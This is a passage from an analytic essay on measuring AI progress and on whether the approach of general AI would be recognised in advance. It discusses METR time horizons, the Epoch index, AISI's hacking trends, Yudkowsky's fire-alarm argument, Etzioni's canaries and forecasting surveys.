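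This is the clearest break in the record of leading models. As with superconductors, the jump began a faster trend. It was much smaller than the jumps AI Impacts counted, each of which exceeded ten years of progress, so a gradualist could reasonably call it minor. But the rate of progress also doubled, and that has already had a larger effect than the jump.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all comparisons of this kind. Each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 131 on an AI index is the same amount of improvement as a rise from 160 to 161. If points near the top of the scale stand for smaller improvements, progress may not have sped up, and if they stand for larger ones, it has sped up more than the index suggests. The index can still be used to rank models, but it can't by itself establish how large a jump was.

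### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experienced people on a collection of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve to estimate how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The AI may finish such a task much sooner than a person would.

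The collection of tasks has to cover a very wide range of difficulty, so METR combined three sets, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest tasks are 66 single steps of software work that take a person one to thirty seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

| Model | Released | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
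|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours |

The first four horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Horizons doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but about every three months from 2024. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they have grown roughly tenfold a year since 2024, compared with threefold before. It attributes the faster pace to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which previously used little computation, and predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of total computation.

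Part of the measured acceleration came from a change in the test tasks. When METR (2026) replaced some old tasks and added longer ones, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model that can do the shorter ones can nearly do the longer ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes their progress in 2024 look more dramatic than it was. But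 the easy stretch can't explain the later progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, when the horizon was well above that stretch and doubled about every four months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of human working time. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's position on it, which makes jumps hard to detect.

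The leading models have also become too good for the tasks to measure them precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. If time horizons double every four months, that range spans more than a year of progress. The data therefore could not show whether Opus 4.6 was a large jump over Opus 4.5 or no advance at all. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

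### Longer tasks and real work

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of gap is easy to miss when a program can mark most of the tasks.

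Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks reveal almost nothing about when AI might replace workers. A program can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR itself had already pointed out these differences from real work. They are good reasons not to conclude that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do most of what an employee does in 12 hours. They are a weaker objection to using the trend to look for jumps in capability, provided the tasks are equally unrealistic every year.

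Data on real work have started to appear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents finished tasks for the company's own researchers without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could manage at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. This is rapid but slower than METR's recent trend. The comparison is rough because, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

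In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from test scores gives 41 and 33 times those lengths. Part of the difference is because METR times generally skilled programmers, who may take far longer than an expert in the particular field, but Naam thinks this accounts for at most a factor of ten. If he is right, test scores can jump while agents get little better at everyday work. The gap doesn't rule out a jump in everyday work, since one improvement, such as noticing when a request is unclear, could raise success on many tasks at once.

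### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses a similar method to measure their hacking ability. Its tasks include finding a flaw in a program and using it to break into a system, and it measures the length of each task by the time a human expert would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the length of task models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026, AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that newer results had "substantially exceeded" earlier trends.

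OpenAI later called Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and said it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software. Companies have reason to describe their new products as jumps, but AISI had independently found unusually fast progress a few months earlier.

Hacking suits reinforcement learning, as mathematics does, because a program can check whether an attack worked. A few results above a trend aren't enough to tell whether capabilities jumped once or began improving faster, and after o1 the Epoch index showed both. Either way, anyone who had relied on the eight-month doubling time for hacking would have expected these abilities later than they arrived.

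### One model on several measures

Whether Astra looks like a jump depends heavily on the measure. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 162 on the Epoch index in late April 2026. Astra came out 133 days later, in early September. At 14 points a year, the best score should have risen by about 5 points in that time, to 167, which is the score Epoch gave Astra.

The match is a little lucky. GPT-5.5 Pro was above the trend, and Epoch's fitted line gives 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. By AI Impacts' formula, Astra was about six weeks ahead of that line. Epoch also revises old scores as new results come in. Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* gives GPT-5.5 Pro's earlier score as 159, so someone doing the calculation in spring would have predicted 164. But even an error of 3 points equals less than three months of progress.

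Several other measures give quite different pictures of the same model:

- On the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Astra was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports.
- On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, double the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored six weeks before. OpenAI advertises 99%, but that figure relies on the company's own memory features, so it isn't comparable with the score for Opus 5.
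- FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems in mathematics that Epoch launched in July 2025. The best model then solved about 5% of them, the record was 31% by January 2026, and Astra scored 97.6%.
- *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The estimate for Astra is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

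The FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, which has 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. Someone who made no mistakes would probably still have scored below 100% on the original set.

The way percentages behave explains much of the rest. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 165 on the Epoch scale, and every five points of ability multiply a model's odds of solving a problem by ten:

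| Model's ability | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| 155 | 1% |
| 160 | 9% |
| 165 | 50% |
| 170 | 91% |
| 175 | 99% |

If ability rises by a steady 14 points a year, the test score goes from 9% to 91% in under nine months, after years close to zero. A single test can therefore make steady progress look like a sudden jump, which newspapers would report as a breakthrough. Researchers also tend to design new tests around things that current models can't do, so scores start near zero and rise steeply soon after people begin to pay attention.

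On ARC-AGI-3, scores from the Standard harness fit this pattern surprisingly well. The best score rose from 0.5% in late March to 30.2% in late July. A straight line through those two points predicts about 40% for early September, far below Astra's 62.7% in that harness. But the odds of success grew 86-fold in those four months. If they had kept growing at the same exponential rate, they would have grown about 4.5-fold in the next six weeks, giving a score of 66%, slightly above Astra's. Two points make a very weak trend, so they can't establish that Astra was on schedule. The example shows only that a score can double in six weeks without a jump.

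The result for tasks without written reasoning is harder to explain away. It is measured in minutes, which have no upper limit that would flatten the curve, and Astra reached a level more than three years before the researchers expected it. They stress that Astra solved almost every task in their collection, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would be more than a year earlier than expected, and AISI's separate estimate for mathematics was 30 minutes. If general AI depends heavily on an ability like this one, forecasts based on the Epoch index could fail to show how close it is.

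A composite index can hide a jump in a single ability. If a model improves greatly on one test out of dozens and slightly on the rest, its overall score rises only a little. The index also leaves out any ability that none of its tests measure. Ordinary tests don't check whether a model gets better at a job after a year of doing it, so a model that gained this ability might score no higher than its predecessor.

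### A faster trend inside one company

The most recent evidence of acceleration comes from models the public can't use. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI's help with research. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

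Whether this counts as a jump depends on which models one includes. Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by the released models alone, Claude Mythos Preview could have been a single step up, with no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models rule that out because they continue the faster trend.

Naam replies that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Epoch's figures partly support him. Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind the best model when it came out in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026. Over that period, Anthropic's best released model improved by about 23 points a year, while the best model from any company improved by about 17. Catching up can't explain the unreleased models Anthropic trained after taking the lead, but these are few, and outsiders can't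 test them.

Other companies' models do not yet show a doubling. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 on Epoch's since late 2024. The difference is small enough that the choice of tests or starting date might explain it.

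## Would the approach of general AI be recognised in advance?

According to premise 5, informed people would recognise a gradual approach to general AI before it arrived. That doesn't follow from premise 4, because people can overlook small steps, or see them and disagree about where they lead. People outside a company may also be unable to see the steps. METR's investigation dated the faster progress inside Anthropic to October 2025, but METR published the result in November 2026, so for about a year outsiders had little way of knowing about it.

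### The smoke-filled room

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for general AI. He began with an experiment in which smoke came through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire (Latane and Darley, 1968, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*). Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three students with no actors, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If students in these groups had behaved as they did alone, at least one of the three would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

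Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened. Each student tries to appear calm while checking the reactions of the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it too. He points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because the alarm makes leaving socially acceptable.

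He thinks there have been many signs of progress in AI, but there will never be one that is generally recognised as a warning. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so critics can always say that a success shows the task was easy, as they rightly said of Deep Blue. He also argues that when a technology arrives depends on what the best-informed project knows, while almost everyone else judges from average knowledge. Three months before his reactor ran, Enrico Fermi knew how to build it, but a physicist outside the project might still have thought it was decades away.

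Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a word such as "it" refers to. Programs scored 50 to 60% at the time. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71% in early 2019, and another program reached about 90% before the end of that year, which was within three years of the prediction but apparently not within two.

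Yudkowsky concludes that people who can barely predict two years ahead shouldn't be confident about ten. This doesn't quite follow, because general AI needs many abilities at once. A researcher could be unsure whether each ability will arrive in the next two years and still reasonably doubt that all of them will arrive within ten. But that researcher should at least be able to say which abilities will take longest, and the panel found this hard.

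### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021) doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, but people accompanied by actors stayed where they were. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

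Grace thinks people rarely wait for one decisive signal. Evidence builds up, people discuss it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. People could come to agree in this way that the world is round, without any single event convincing everyone. Grace admits that the process is slower than it should be when people are afraid of looking foolish.

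Events since 2017 support her on one point. Yudkowsky expected people to stay roughly as uncertain as they were until general AI was very close. He imagined sceptics just before general AI arrived still pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. LLMs have held sensible conversations for years, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote papers, though bad ones. Expert opinion has moved a long way in response. But sceptics have also pointed to new shortcomings, as Yudkowsky predicted.

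The Covid-19 pandemic fits Grace's argument less well, because concern that builds gradually is useful only if it builds faster than the problem. In January and February 2020 the evidence was public and growing, and some people spoke up early, yet many governments did little until the virus was spreading in their own countries.

Yudkowsky's claim also differs from premise 5. He denies that there will be a sign that everyone accepts, whereas premise 5 requires only that informed people recognise what is happening. He could be right that there will be no such sign even if half of all AI researchers correctly saw general AI coming five years ahead. But the other half would be equally well qualified, so a government or a newspaper reader would have no easy way to tell which half to believe.

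### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to name the signs in advance. In an article in early 2020 he called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because gas would overcome a bird before it harmed a person. He rejected victories at games as signs, since people had done most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution. He also rejected the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because he thought a machine that could really do this would already have reached human level. That left four signs:

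| Etzioni's canary | What he had in mind | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | AI decides what to learn, gathers and labels the data, and sets the goal | Agents can run whole experiments, but people still choose most of the questions |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving among unpredictable people | Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within set areas |
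| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, considering complications and consulting other doctors | LLMs do well at diagnosis and in written consultations, but none does a doctor's whole job |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | LLMs do this routinely |

In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, an interview from October 2020, Etzioni said that none of his canaries, which he described as tripwires, had fallen. As long as they stayed alive, general AI was still hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries out". The interview opened with GPT-3, which he said could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. Just over two years later, the last of his canaries became the first to fall when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3.

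Etzioni also said he would test a machine that supposedly passed for human by first giving it the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600 on the exam's reading, writing and maths sections. That score alone would not have satisfied Etzioni, whose other requirements included a coherent essay and the kinds of mistakes people make.

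One of Etzioni's examples shows how an informed person can judge the state of AI by the wrong system. He told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know, and he took this as a sign of how little AI understood, since Alexa could not work out whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag. But problems of this kind are called Winograd schemas, and a research program had already solved about nine in ten of them. Alexa was a consumer product, well behind what laboratories had built.

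### How people reacted to the signs

Oren Etzioni wrote that after a "canary", or warning sign of human-level AI, collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* replies that the canaries were supposed to show that human-level AI was close, and that preparing for it might take many years. A sign can't easily show that general AI is close and also leave ample time to prepare. The ability to do a doctor's whole job, for example, is a convincing sign because it is close to general AI, and for the same reason it leaves little time.

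The critic was far more worried than Etzioni, but agreed that AI probably would not formulate its own learning problems within ten years. Six years later, by Anthropic's account, AI was doing about a quarter of the company's research and development. That isn't quite what Etzioni described, and METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed. Still, AI is closer to this warning sign than even the critic expected.

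*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* reports that AI has met benchmarks people once proposed as signs that general AI was imminent, yet few people concluded that it was. It adds that some saw ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because it made the public much more aware of AI and was followed by much more work on AI safety. But people didn't agree on what ChatGPT meant for when general AI would arrive.

Etzioni described any fundamental new ability as an early warning, though a defender could say that one dead canary out of four is not enough. He did not say how many had to die or how long people would then have, so anyone can decide afterwards that a sign was less important than it had seemed. Signs are more useful if people write down beforehand what they will conclude from them.

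### Mapping the milestones

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a more systematic way to choose signs. They start from the idea that one advance can make many others possible, as deep learning did in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Someone who had known how much depended on deep learning could have watched for it.

In their procedure, researchers first ask experts from many fields what present systems lack, and turn each answer into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day rather than about the route to human-level AI, which would not draw on their expertise. The experts then draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would enable progress on the second. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones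 with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that everything beyond them depends on.

For a trial, they used interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science and neuroscience. The target was a system that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically useful work. They then drew the map themselves, so it is only an illustration. The book version of *Artificial Canaries* lists three candidates:

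- Representations with parts that a system can separate and recombine, so that it can apply one pattern to many different things. This might underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning.
- Flexible memory, which might unlock continual learning.
- The ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

It is surprisingly hard to say which of these have occurred. LLMs are now excellent at grammar and mathematics. Either they have acquired the first ability without anyone announcing it, or mathematics did not require it and the map was wrong. Researchers would have to study the models' internals to find out, and might still disagree. Flexible memory is clearer, because LLMs still lack continual learning.

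The two lists therefore have different weaknesses. Anyone can see whether a car drives itself, but a company might achieve that by a method that is useless for anything else. An ability that underlies many others would be more informative, but people may not be able to tell when a system has it.

*Artificial Canaries* also notes that achieving such an ability could lead to very rapid progress on later milestones, which would leave little time to respond. If continual learning is the last major ability missing, the warning sign that depends on flexible memory might appear only months before general AI arrives.

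### How well have forecasters done?

Cremer and Whittlestone complain that expert surveys show how much experts disagree, but not who is more accurate or what would change their minds. Some forecasts are now old enough to check. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

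The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, and says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. To count as general, the AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

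People whose forecasts of benchmark scores were too low may also be too cautious about general AI, but they may not be, because AI agents have done much worse in ordinary work than on tests. An expert could badly underestimate test scores and still be right to expect general AI around 2050.

AI Impacts asks published AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, their combined answers gave an even chance of this happening by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047, and a later survey put it at 2042. The respondents had clearly noticed something between 2022 and 2023, since the date moved 13 years closer. But forecasters who make good use of the evidence should be about as likely to move their date later as earlier. Two large revisions in the same direction suggest, though they don't prove, that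 the researchers were slow to adjust.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the first of these surveys, the typical forecast for machines doing every task was about 44 years away. Other researchers, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, typically said about 121 years. They had first given dates for several particular jobs, which may have pushed their final date later. Even so, a gap of nearly eighty years between the answers to such similar questions suggests that few respondents had a worked-out view of either.

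On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI has recently moved later, from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. The expected wait stayed at about six years, although a year and a half had passed. The median for the site's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, was August 2028. That question requires a single system to pass a kind of Turing test, solve Winograd schemas, do well at SAT maths and explore most of an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. LLMs might match people at most useful work before anyone arranges that combination of tests, so the exact criteria could account for part of the delay.

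Informed people have noticed a great deal, since almost all of these dates are far earlier than the ones their predecessors gave ten years ago. The dates still differ by nearly two decades, partly because they are based on different definitions. If general AI arrives in 2030, some of these people will have recognised its approach, but it will have surprised most of the experts on the institute's panel.

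### What hides progress

Forecasters don't see all the evidence, for three reasons. Companies don't release some of the models they develop, and release others only after months of testing. They also use their best models first for their own research, where outsiders can't see the results. And once a model reaches the top score on a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. With its original tasks, METR could not distinguish a time horizon of 16 hours from one of 60.

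The first two matter most if AI speeds up AI research. A company with a model much better at research than any on the market might earn more by using it than by selling it. Customers would then see only weaker products, and the gap between those and the best model would be widest when it mattered most. Yudkowsky thinks there is a significant chance that little will be visible outside the leading project before general AI exists, much as most people first learned of the atomic bomb from the news about Hiroshima.

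The comparison is limited because the United States government paid for the bomb in secret, while AI companies get money from investors, who want to hear about progress, and from customers, who want to use the results. The companies' data centres are visible from the air, and their employees move to rival companies. Secrecy can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

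### What reveals it

Companies usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its test results and the risks they found. System cards are valuable evidence, but they normally come out at the same time as the model, so they give no advance warning of it. Outside evaluators can give more warning. In May 2026, about four months before OpenAI released Astra, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI was improving unusually fast at hacking. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found a trend that no outsider could have found in the test scores of released models.

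A company can also set thresholds in advance and say what it will do when a model crosses them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. A Critical model is, roughly, one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. On 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model.

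This is the closest thing so far to an agreed alarm. The company had defined the level beforehand, declared that its model had reached it even though this meant more restrictions on the product, and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. People respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and a threshold with a planned response works in a similar way. But the alarm came late for the public, since the first Critical model followed the first High one by seven months, and OpenAI warned about Astra only 27 days before its release.

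It was also an alarm about hacking, one ability among many. The same framework has a Critical level for self-improvement, which AI would reach if, for example, it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept doing so for several months. That would be much better evidence that general AI was near. But the company would measure this itself, and several generations of models might already have passed by the time the speed-up had lasted for months.

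### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for a slower pace, and the 22 researchers gave their warning of an intelligence explosion in the same month.

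These people have seen models that the public has not, and several of them would lose money if progress slowed. If general AI were plainly decades away, it would be odd for the heads of competing companies to say such things at the same time.

There are reasons to discount them. A company head who warns that his technology is becoming too powerful is also advertising it, and a company in the lead may gain if its rivals have to slow down. Some of the concern was about particular incidents and about hacking, which could justify caution even if general AI were far off. Similar calls have come before. In March 2023 an open letter signed by Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The laboratories carried on, and more than three years later most researchers still didn't think general AI had arrived.

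Other well-informed people disagree about whether general AI is approaching. In September 2026 Yann LeCun still called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus denied that Astra was general AI, though one could deny that and still expect general AI soon. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, but that is a view about the remedy and gives little indication of when he expects general AI.

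The calls are good evidence that many insiders believe general AI is approaching, and weaker evidence that they are right. In one respect they count against Yudkowsky's comparison with a smoke-filled room, where people stay quiet for fear of embarrassment. Several of the most prominent people in the field have said publicly that general AI is approaching, so embarrassment can't be the main reason others don't. LeCun, for example, knows their views and disagrees. People will regard the calls of 2026 as ample warning if general AI arrives in 2028, and as a false alarm if it arrives in 2060.

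### How much notice would a smooth trend give?

Suppose everyone agreed to treat METR's time horizon as the sign to watch, and it kept growing smoothly. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly 10.4 times as long, so reaching a month-long horizon from 16 hours would take about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubled every four months, as in recent estimates, or 24 months if it doubled every seven, as in the longer record since 2019.

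| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

The table illustrates how little notice a smooth trend can give. It isn't a forecast of general AI, since nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to it. A model with a month-long horizon would still fail at half of month-long tasks, and it might learn nothing from a year in a job. On the same trend, someone who thinks general AI requires a year-long horizon gets twice as much notice as someone who thinks a month is enough.

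The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's figure was a minimum. If the true horizon was already 32 hours, one doubling had already happened, and the remaining time would be less than ten months instead of 14. The pace might change too. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, a month-long horizon would arrive after 12 months. If companies ran short of chips or money, it would take longer.

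Advance notice also depends on someone being able to measure the models' progress. To test for a month-long horizon, METR would need tasks that take skilled people a month, and would have to pay people to do them. Twenty such tasks with three people on each would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person. If METR started preparing the test only when models were close to that horizon, the models might reach it before the test was ready.
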